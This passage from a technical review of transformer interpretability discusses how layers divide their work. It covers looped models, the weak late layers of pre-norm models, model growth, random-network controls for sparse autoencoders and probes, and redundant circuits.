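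When the researchers decoded the two streams partway through, H always contained a complete proposed solution, even if it was wrong. L left some cells undecided, and the undecided cells changed from step to step. Cells also attended more to nearby cells or, in Sudoku, to cells in the same row, column or box during L updates than during H updates.

When Shen and colleagues added the puzzle to both updates, L no longer had visible undecided cells, although the training loss still applied only to H. The loss alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why L was incomplete before the change. The network apparently needs some signal of which stream it is updating.

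Sudoku models that added different amounts of the puzzle to the two updates were also more accurate, solving about 59% of the test puzzles, compared with about 51% for those that added equal amounts. With equal amounts, a learned label at the start of the sequence raised accuracy from 52% to 58%. Adding the label to every token instead didn't help. An earlier design with two separate networks scored 55%, so separate weights gave no advantage here. The effect on mazes was smaller and mostly within the variation between runs.

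### What carries over to language

Text usually lacks the definite intermediate steps of Sudoku and graph walks. The two-stream design also gives the network a signal of which update it is performing. Most looped language models have one stream and no such signal, though their input still provides some information about which pass is running. In Ouro, for example, the first pass starts from plain token embeddings, and later passes start from a stream that is already close to a prediction.

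Wu, Hu and Zhang tested Ouro 2.6B on simple language. The text described a letter passing from one person to another, and the model had to identify who held it after a given number of transfers. They fine-tuned Ouro on one to four transfers, froze it, and trained a map on up to eight. Ouro answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly with the map and none without it. When they copied only the attention patterns of selected heads from the runs with the map, it answered 248 correctly.

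A language model's shared layers can therefore change what they do when their input changes. But the sentences followed a fixed form and the researchers trained the map for this purpose, so it is unclear how often ordinary pretraining produces such changes.

The mixing score could easily miss changes in a layer's role between passes. For example, a head that attends only to the next node and a head that attends only to the node after it both score zero. Blayney and colleagues also compared the attention patterns themselves and found that each layer's pattern most resembled the same layer's pattern in other passes. This makes large changes of role unlikely in the models they studied, but the comparison is an average and could hide changes in a few heads or on particular kinds of text.

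### Are separate weights necessary for separate roles?

Different roles don't require separate weights in general, since the network that solved Sudoku used one set for two roles. The evidence for language models is less direct. Ouro runs the same 24 layers four times and goes through a similar sequence of stages each time, instead of stretching one sequence over all 96 steps. But those 24 layers have different weights from one another, so this doesn't show that one layer could perform all the stages in turn. A language model that repeats a single layer would be a stricter test.

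Separate weights do help with prediction. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues compared models that had the same layer size but different amounts of sharing:

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Steps | Loss | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 34.6% |
| Looped in the middle | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 39.9% |
| Fully looped | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 33.8% |
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 16.6% |

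The reasoning tasks involved copying words and tracking the values of variables. Running four layers six times closed almost all of the gap between 4 and 24 separate layers on these tasks, but only about half of the gap in loss. A standard 12-layer model reached a loss of 2.01, better than the looped model with 12 separate layers, so looping didn't always lower the loss. The looped models were also worse than the 24-layer model at recalling facts, which suggests that separate weights matter for storing knowledge even where a computation can be reused.

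Small differences between passes can recover some of the loss. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) kept the main weights shared but gave each pass its own LoRA adapters (small added matrices). In models with 300 million parameters, the adapters helped only slightly with two passes but clearly with four or eight. MoEUT, which also shares layers, instead adds capacity by choosing between several small networks.

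The adapters added 1.1 to 4.3% to the parameters outside the embeddings, while doubling the number of separate layers added 51.4%. At similar training compute, the model with twice as many separate layers still predicted better. Ekbote and colleagues didn't establish whether the adapters give the passes different roles or just more capacity. Measuring the mixing scores and ablating the adapters in one pass at a time would help show which.

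## What additional layers do in deeper models

Looping adds steps without adding weights, but most developers make models deeper by adding layers with their own weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared 132 models from a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones generally scored higher, even after accounting for the width of the stream and the MLPs. The analysis did not account for other differences between the models, such as the amount of training text.

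Additional layers could take on new roles, using the results of the layers below to compute things that a shallower model can't. Alternatively, they could split the same roles into smaller steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) adds a third possibility, which it calls ensemble averaging, where many layers make similar, imperfect estimates and having more of them averages out their errors.

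### A drop in the middle of the stack

Csordás and colleagues studied several Llama and Qwen models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. With a_l and m_l for what the attention and MLP of layer l add to the stream h_l, they measured:

relative contribution = length of (a_l + m_l) / length of h_l

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

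They also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. A positive cosine similarity suggests that the layer strengthens features already there, a negative one that it removes them, and one near zero that it writes something new. After a short positive phase near the bottom, most layers in the first half had negative values. The values turned positive around the middle. This interpretation is approximate, because a layer that removes one feature and writes another can still have a negative value, which doesn't reveal the new feature.

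These measurements come from ten GSM8K problems. The late layers' contributions declined less in the Qwen 3 models, especially the 14B version, although the change in direction was similar.

### What later layers and later tokens use

To see which layers build on each other, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed, relative to its normal size. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and problems, since some layers might matter only rarely.

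Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly affected the layers above it, while skipping one in the second half affected the layers above it much less. But skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore seem to make important adjustments to the prediction without relying much on one another.

The researchers then skipped each layer only up to a certain token and looked at the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. At about the depth where this effect faded, the logit lens predictions began to move quickly towards the model's final prediction. The second half of the model mostly refines the prediction at the current position, which fits the later stages that Lad and colleagues proposed.

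One model, the 64-layer Qwen 3 32B, departed from this pattern. Its early layers seemed to gather information separately, without building on each other's results from earlier tokens. The model began combining information across tokens around layer 40, where a single layer drew on most of what the earlier ones had produced. Its last layers still had little effect on later tokens, but this drop in influence came well past the middle of the network. The 8B and 14B versions resembled Llama, so the difference isn't common to the whole Qwen 3 family. Csordás and colleagues don't explain the difference.

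### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem step by step within one pass, problems with more steps should depend on deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised this dependence with a depth score. With e_l for the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

In a three-layer model with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the effects were 1, 2 and 3, it would be about 2.3.

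The experiment used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts in sequence. In the Llama and Qwen 3 models tested, the score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

A second test replaced the vector at one token and layer with an average vector that carried no information about the problem. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, every number in the question mattered to the answer until about the middle of the model, and none mattered after that. If the model worked through the calculation in order, it would need the numbers for the last step in later layers than those for the first. The result was less clear for a question requiring two facts.

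Both tests could miss steps the model carries out at the position where it gives its answer. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens. Once the answer position has collected all the numbers, the model can keep calculating there, and the numbers' original positions no longer matter. Gurnee and colleagues found intermediate results appearing in order in the upper layers of Claude Opus 4.5. In Llama, the late layers affect one another only weakly, which makes such a sequence less likely.

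*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested five families of models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on relational reasoning problems. It found some evidence that models use fewer layers on easier problems, strongest in models trained with fewer constraints. Transformers therefore do not inherently use the same depth for every problem.

### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

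To test whether a deeper model adds new roles, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's activations from the small model's. They measured:

relative error = length of (actual activation − predicted activation) / length of actual activation

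Csordás and colleagues compared a small model with a large one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. Layer 14 of the small model, for example, would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the large model mostly stretches the same computation over more layers. If it first did everything the small model does and then added new computations, its early layers would match the whole small model and its later layers would be hard to predict.

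Some of this pattern would appear even if the middle layers did different things. Both streams start with information about the current token and end in a form suited to predicting the next one, so they should match at both ends. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar activations.

A linear map could also miss a new role and still have a low error, because the role might involve little of the activations. In Claude, for example, readable intermediate concepts made up only a small part of the activations but had a large effect on the answer. The result is good evidence that the two models share a rough sequence of roles, but weaker evidence that the larger one adds no new ones. It also comes from only one pair of models, partly because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

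### Why late layers weaken in pre-norm models

The architecture puts late layers at a disadvantage before training starts. A pre-norm model scales every layer's input to a standard size, so layers with similar random weights produce outputs of about the same size. The stream they add to grows with depth, so a late layer's output changes it proportionally less.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how fast. Suppose every layer adds a vector u_l of length 1, and the directions are random and independent. The squared length of the sum includes a product of every pair of vectors, but for different layers these products average to zero:

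average of |u_1 + ... + u_n|² = |u_1|² + ... + |u_n|² = n

The stream's length after n layers is therefore about √n, and another output of length 1 is only 1/√n as long as the stream.

| Outputs already in the stream | Length of the stream | Relative size of the next output | How far it turns the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 1/8 | 7° |

The last column assumes that the new output is at right angles to the stream. If the outputs point partly the same way, the stream grows faster. The change in the stream's direction matters because the next layer normalises its input and so responds mainly to direction.

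Late layers could learn larger weights to keep up, but most developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. A second obstacle, described by Figliolia and Millidge (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, is that normalisation removes information about the stream's length at each token, so a layer can match its output to the average length but not to unusually long or short streams.

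Weight decay only partly limits how large a layer's output can be. The normalisation step usually has its own learned scaling factors, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* attributes the large outputs of late layers mainly to these factors. In Llama 3.1 70B, layer outputs grow with depth, but more slowly than the residual stream.

The square-root rule doesn't match how the relative contribution of layers falls in Llama. Under that rule, it would fall by 84% between layers 1 and 40 and by a further 29% between layers 40 and 80, but it stayed fairly steady in the first half and then fell abruptly. Training must have offset the growth of the residual stream in the first half, at least in part. The rule explains why strong late layers are harder to learn, but not why the drop comes halfway through the model.

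### How much of the refinement role comes from design?

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak contribution of late layers, the "curse" of the title, to pre-norm. They removed single layers from several pre-norm models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a late layer usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the late layers mattered more than the early ones.

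BERT also differs from the pre-norm models in its training task and was evaluated on a different test, so researchers trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the position of normalisation. The post-norm model again depended more on its late layers, while most layers after the first could be removed from the pre-norm model with little loss of accuracy. Both models had the same text and training loss, so the position of normalisation must have caused the difference. The refinement role of late layers is therefore partly a result of the model's design, even though no one assigned it.

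Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mattered for the output probabilities. This can be consistent with the small losses of accuracy, because a late layer can make the probabilities more accurate without changing which answer is most likely. That improvement would lower the next-token loss but leave a multiple-choice score unchanged.

The theory that Sun, Song and colleagues give for the curse is less certain than the experiment. Normalisation divides small changes in the stream by the stream's length, so a layer's output can't respond strongly to them if the stream is too long. They show that the stream's squared length grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. Their conclusion that very deep layers barely transform their input depends on exponential growth, so it doesn't follow from the slower growth in the table above.

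### A disputed remedy

Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling to make late layers contribute more. It multiplies the normalised input to layer l by 1/√l. This lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model, and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. The residual stream also grew less, and removing late layers from a small model did more harm than it did without the scaling.

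The square-root calculation doesn't predict this benefit. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 64 adds a vector of length 1/8 to a stream of length 2.2. That is about 1/17 of the stream's length, half the layer's share without the scaling. Any gain in the late layers' influence must come from how their weights develop during training.

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found no such gain. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. With LayerNorm Scaling, the depth score was lower than in the standard model, and predictions approached their final form earlier in the stack. The larger model's loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without.

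The two groups' models differed in several ways. Kapl and colleagues trained theirs for much longer, so an early advantage could have disappeared. The starting weights may also matter. In a 250-million-parameter model, Sun, Song and colleagues lowered perplexity from 21.92 to 20.35 with the scaling alone, and to 20.98 with only smaller starting weights in part of each layer. Using both gave 20.79, so the scaling added little when the starting weights were already smaller.

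Later comparisons also found little benefit from depth. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten designs, making the models narrower as they got deeper to keep them at about 400 million parameters. It used the best learning rate for each design, which for LayerNorm Scaling was five times the rate for ordinary pre-norm. LayerNorm Scaling's loss still didn't improve consistently with depth. Shiwei Liu, who helped propose LayerNorm Scaling, also co-wrote *DepthBench*. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained much deeper models and found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm stopped improving only after 256.

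Keeping the residual stream's norm small doesn't by itself make late layers stronger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing the sum of n outputs by √n to prevent very large activations. This can make training more stable, but it shrinks old and new outputs equally, so the newest output still makes up the same share of the stream.

Figliolia and Millidge change the balance directly by scaling each layer's output to the current length of the stream. Their first version was unstable because outputs pointing in the same direction as the stream made the stream grow exponentially. They therefore keep only the part of each output at right angles to the stream. This lowered the training loss, most in the deepest models.

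### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues found that models used their late layers more when they started shallow and gained layers during training. An existing method, MIDAS, starts with four layers, then repeatedly copies a block of four from near the middle and inserts the copies there. Their version, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle. In an eight-layer model, MIDAS copies layers 1 to 4 and LIDAS copies layers 3 to 6.

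They compared 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens:

| Model | Loss | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Growth also reduced the computation needed for training by about 22%, because the models were shallow for part of the run.

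On a task tracking the values of variables, the standard model reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, so their late layers had more influence on later tokens.

Task scores don't depend only on how much of its depth a model uses. LayerNorm Scaling raised scores on the simple reasoning tasks by almost ten percentage points despite a lower depth score. The standard and LIDAS models had the same loss, although they used their late layers differently. Next-token prediction can therefore produce models with the same finished architecture and the same loss that divide the work differently among their layers.

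The additional layers in the grown models seem to repeat existing roles instead of adding new ones. Swapping whole four-layer blocks in the middle of MIDAS did relatively little harm, whereas the same swaps quickly reduced the standard model's accuracy. Reversing the order of four layers harmed MIDAS more, especially when the four layers spanned two neighbouring blocks.

The layers within a block also have different functions. Skipping the second layer of a block had a particularly strong effect on the third, which drew directly on almost all the layers below it, perhaps combining their results. This arrangement recurred from block to block, much like the four-layer cycle in *From Growing to Looping*. Kapl and colleagues repeated the benchmark tests with a second random seed only for the smaller models.

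### Giving layers other routes to earlier results

Two newer designs replace the plain sum of the layers' outputs with a learned combination. Hyper-Connections keep several residual streams side by side and learn how to mix them. Full Attention Residuals take a weighted average of the earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input.

In the comparison by Wang, Huang and colleagues, these two designs benefited most clearly from extra depth. The last two columns show how often skipping a late layer strongly changed a later one, and how often swapping two late layers raised the loss by more than 15%:

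| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strong effects between late layers | Harmful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

All the models had about the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones were narrower. In the pre-norm models, the extra layers didn't make up for the lost width. The other two designs kept improving up to 70 layers.

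Swapping did more harm in these designs, which suggests that their late layers are less interchangeable. Many still weren't essential on their own, since removing most single layers from the Hyper-Connections model caused only a modest loss of accuracy. At 1.6 billion parameters, Full Attention Residuals still benefited from depth, but Hyper-Connections no longer clearly did. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that Hyper-Connections needs more careful tuning at larger sizes.

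These results are evidence against a general rule that late layers only refine predictions. Even with the same kind of text and the same loss, changing how layers receive the outputs of earlier layers changes how much the late layers depend on each other.

### Can sparsity help?

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that late layers become more useful when fewer parts of a model interact. The paper uses "sparsity" to mean anything that reduces the number of active weights, attention links or separate computations.

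Researchers counted effective layers by replacing each layer with the linear map that best approximated it. A layer counted as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%. A 16-layer model had 13 effective layers and a 32-layer model had 18, so doubling the depth added only five. The test measures how much a layer does beyond a linear map, so it could miss a layer whose linear computation is important.

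Weight decay had mixed effects in 1.2-billion-parameter models:

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Share of effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 81% |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 69% |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 63% |

Moderate weight decay made late layers more effective. If its main effect were to stop their outputs from growing with the residual stream, removing it should have helped instead. Weight decay also limits how much earlier layers add to the stream, so the late layers have less growth to compensate for. Too much weight decay damaged the model even though the stream kept getting smaller, so a small stream alone doesn't make layers useful.

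Other forms of sparsity had similar effects. Training on longer texts made attention more concentrated and raised the share of effective layers from 69% at 256 tokens to 81% at 2,048. The share then fell to 75% at 8,192 tokens. Sharing keys and values between attention heads raised the share from 81% to 87%, which is only one more layer out of 16.

The largest change came from mixture-of-experts models, which replace the MLP with many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. The share of effective layers was 81% in an ordinary model and 94% in a mixture-of-experts model with about the same number of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model had about seven times as many total parameters, so the extra capacity could also explain the improvement.

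Muhtar and colleagues then combined several of these changes in a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. The share of effective layers rose from 53% (about 17 layers) to 75% (about 24), the same share as in their ordinary 16-layer model. Their theory assumes that which weights are active doesn't depend on the weights' values. This isn't true when the sparsity develops during training, so the evidence for a benefit comes mainly from the experiments.

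### The training task or the architecture?

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found late layers with weak effects in protein models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences. The pattern was stronger in larger models. Models that didn't predict the sequence from left to right also had weak effects in their early layers. The training task may therefore influence which layers matter, but late layers can have weak effects without next-token prediction.

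To test the task and the architecture together, Csordás and colleagues trained standard transformers and MoEUT, a looped mixture-of-experts design that several of them helped develop, on arithmetic problems written as a question followed by an answer. A looped layer can apply the same computation to a result from an earlier pass, while a standard model has to learn that computation separately at each depth.

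For each architecture, one version learned to predict the whole text and the other only the answer. The numbers in a question are mostly unpredictable, so a model that predicts the whole text must learn to spread its probability over many possible digits. The answer, however, is predictable if the model can do the calculation.

The models did well on problems like those in training. On longer chains of multiplication and division, their accuracies were:

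| Architecture | Trained to predict question and answer | Trained to predict only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Training only on answers, rather than on the whole text, raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in the standard model and 27 in MoEUT. Csordás and colleagues erased the information at individual tokens and found that the standard model hardly used the second half of its layers when trained on the whole text, but used more of its layers when trained only on answers. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard model under both kinds of training, and the difference was greater when they were trained only on answers.

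How much a model uses its depth therefore depends on both the task and the architecture. But greater use of depth doesn't guarantee a better result, since MoEUT scored below the standard model when both had to predict the question.

The training signal may explain the effect of the task. Without a loss on the question, the computation at the question's tokens learns only from errors in the answer, which is the reverse of myopic training. The upper layers no longer have to refine a guess about the question's next digit. However, all the training is now directed at answers, and that alone could improve accuracy. Training on both questions and answers, but giving the answers more weight, would help separate the two effects.

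MoEUT differs from the standard model in both its shared layers and its experts, so the comparison can't show which matters. Csordás and colleagues also judged the use of depth from only four examples. All the models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps at least to some extent, a pattern they hadn't found in the large pretrained models.

Fine-tuning changed this much less. After Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, its late layers seemed to matter more, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. Leaving the question out of the loss made no visible difference.

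## Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

Some differences between layers exist before training begins. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's untrained model, for example, activations at different positions were already more alike in deeper layers. Researchers can check for such differences by repeating a measurement on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the random network shows the same pattern across layers, the pattern isn't evidence that the model learned anything. If only the trained network shows it, training was necessary, though the architecture may have been necessary too.

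The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar result: a simple probe on the activations of a BERT model with entirely random weights had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

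### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can randomise all of a network or only part of it, and each choice tests a different explanation:

| What is random | What stays trained | Where a surviving pattern could come from |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Nothing | The architecture or the text |
| All layers | Embedding and unembedding | The architecture, the text, or similarities between words in the embedding table |
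| Some layers | Everything else | Any of the above, or the layers that stayed trained |
| The token vectors, with a new one each time a token occurs | All layers | Anything that doesn't depend on which words are in the text |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing a model with its own partly trained checkpoints, which shows when a pattern appears.

A network's weights can also be much smaller or larger at the start of training than at the end, which changes how sharp its attention is and how fast its residual stream grows. Researchers can control for this difference by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.

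In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a network that makes predictions from tables instead of text. For each layer, they counted how many directions it takes to account for 90% of the variance in the activations. In the trained network, this number rose to between 2.9 and 7.5 times its starting value on four datasets, then fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.3. When they randomised the 24 main layers and kept the trained parts before and after them, the number stayed flat, so those parts can't produce the rise and fall by themselves. The test can't show which of the 24 layers matter, because they were all randomised together.

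### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these controls to sparse autoencoders. They trained a separate autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer studied in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did this for the trained models, for models at the first step of training, and for models with newly drawn weights, either keeping the trained embeddings or redrawing those too. They also ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of the token vectors.

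An autoencoder has too many features for people to check by hand, so Heap and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to score 100 features from each autoencoder. They gave Llama passages in which a feature was active, and it generated a description of the feature. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

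In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when every token was given fresh noise. A high score therefore seems to require only that each token has a consistent vector, which is also true in a random network.

A short calculation shows how a random layer can keep such features readable. Suppose a few active sources z, such as the presence of particular words, combine through a matrix D to give the activation x. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives:

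Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few sources are still active, but their directions in the activations are different. The sparse autoencoder can learn the new directions, so it can find a feature for a word even though the layer learned nothing about that word. Real layers also contain attention and nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this explanation accounts for.

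The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues speculate that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to describe. Their autoencoders had 64 features for every dimension of the stream, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoder had enough features for one per token. That would especially help random networks, whose features mostly respond to single tokens. However, when Heap and colleagues varied the autoencoder's size in the 160-million-parameter model from about 12,000 to 98,000 features, the scores stayed stable and the networks' ranking did not change. The number of features alone may therefore not explain why the gap narrows in larger models.

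Another measurement did separate trained networks from random ones. With p_t for the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, they computed:

entropy = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 1.39. In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth. In random networks, it tended to stay low, and features responded to single words such as "trainers" or "papers". So training, rather than the architecture, makes deeper features respond to a wider range of tokens.

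High entropy doesn't make a feature meaningful, though, since features in the networks that received noise had high entropy at every layer. The best evidence comes from features that respond to many tokens and fit a description. Heap and colleagues found some of these in the trained Pythia 6.9B but not in the random versions.

The same control would be useful for Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that features in deeper layers of Gemma stay active for longer. Random attention mixes neighbouring tokens too, so a randomised Gemma might show some of the same increase.

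### When the autoencoder is partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each feature. In different versions, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They tested these versions mainly on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

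| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with limited movement is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. The good scores therefore show that these tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but they don't show that learning is unnecessary.

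Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK, the design that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. A feature that seems to be missing from a layer may therefore be present but too rare for the autoencoder to find.

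### Concepts that appear only in trained models

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, got a very different result from random networks, using a method that doesn't involve an autoencoder. They ran each vocabulary token through a model on its own and recorded only whether each number in the residual stream was positive or negative. They then checked whether words for the same concept, such as animals or professions, had matching signs. For each dimension of the stream, they computed:

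score = (1 + |p_concept − p_other|) / 2

Here p_concept is the share of the concept's words with a positive value in that dimension, and p_other is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. If the value is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other tokens, the score is 0.8. A concept counted as found if at least one dimension scored 0.75 or more.

This method found all 175 tested concepts in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and none in versions with random weights. It found 11 in a Mistral 7B with random weights, which Nalagatla and colleagues attribute to Mistral's smaller vocabulary. They also searched the random models for groups of related tokens without specifying any concepts in advance. The only group they found, in Mistral, contained "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". They used only one set of random weights for each model, so the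 Mistral result of 11 concepts could differ with another set.

This is compatible with the results for Pythia because the two methods require different things. A sparse autoencoder can find a readable feature in any direction if a single word has a consistent vector. The sign test requires many different words with related meanings to agree in sign along one of the stream's existing dimensions. Random weights preserve the difference between "dog" and "table", but nothing in them makes the vectors for "dog" and "horse" similar.

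The concepts still don't tell us much about the roles of layers. Nalagatla and colleagues also found all 175 of them in the embedding tables of the trained Qwen and Gemma, before any layer had run, and at least 98% at every depth of the trained models. The random models had random embeddings too, so most of the difference between the trained and random models could come from the embedding table. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers would show how much the layers contribute.

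Nalagatla and colleagues found one pattern that remained in the random models. Whatever the prompt, the values of all the dimensions spread out from layer to layer, as the square-root calculation for pre-norm models predicts for random layers. Training made the arrangement within this spread uneven and lopsided. Researchers would therefore learn little about the effects of training from finding that activations grow with depth, but might learn more from finding which values grow.

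### Why a probe can find information the model doesn't use

A probe can learn to predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a for the tense of a verb and b for whether its subject is plural, and the rest of the model computes 3b. A probe can predict the tense perfectly from a, although changing a never changes the output. The residual stream of a real model can easily contain such unused information.

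Different words have different vectors, and the layers of a random network usually keep them different. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn which vectors go with which label, even though the network itself is untrained.

Researchers can estimate how much a probe has memorised by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which they assign each word an arbitrary label. If the probes identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 90%, the part-of-speech probe could owe most of its accuracy to memorising individual words. If accuracy on the arbitrary labels is only 40%, the activations must make parts of speech easier to learn than arbitrary groupings. More limited probes, such as linear ones, have less capacity to memorise.

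But even a probe that passes this test may detect information that the model doesn't use. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the directions that encode a property and measure how the model's predictions change. For comparison, they also need to remove the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations can make the predictions worse.

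When Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the signs that identified a concept, the scores of its words fell, while reversing random dimensions did not have this effect. But forcing the signs towards their expected values didn't raise the scores. To make the models write about a concept, the researchers had to use a different set of dimensions. How well a dimension detected the concept had almost no correlation with how much it helped produce it. A layer where a concept is easy to read may therefore be a poor guide to where the model prepares to write about it.

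Interventions can introduce misleading replacement values or cause other components to compensate, as happens in deletion tests. Redundancy between components can also make one mechanism look like several.

### Circuits that look different but do the same job

A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLPs and connections between them that is enough to perform a particular task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits perform different computations. They gave five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which six tokens appeared early in the text and the first five appeared again at the end. The model had to predict the sixth.

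The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four. An automated method removed connections that had little effect on the output, leaving a circuit. They ran it three times per condition, giving 75 circuits.

In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones. But in Pythia 1.4B, most of the variation in the circuits' connections had nothing to do with frequency. Circuits extracted separately from the same frequency range shared only about 39% of their combined connections, compared with about 37% for circuits from different ranges.

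To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections helped in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in the condition where they were found. The researchers also replaced activations from one frequency range with activations from another. The four larger models then gave the answer from the run that supplied the replacements in at least 94% of cases, almost exactly as often as when both runs used the same range.

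The extraction method seems to select among interchangeable routes, so small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. With the logit lens, rare tokens approached their final form as answers later than common ones did, at 78 to 90% of the models' depth compared with 61 to 72%. An answer can therefore become readable in a later layer without a different mechanism.

### Testing a method where specialisation is known

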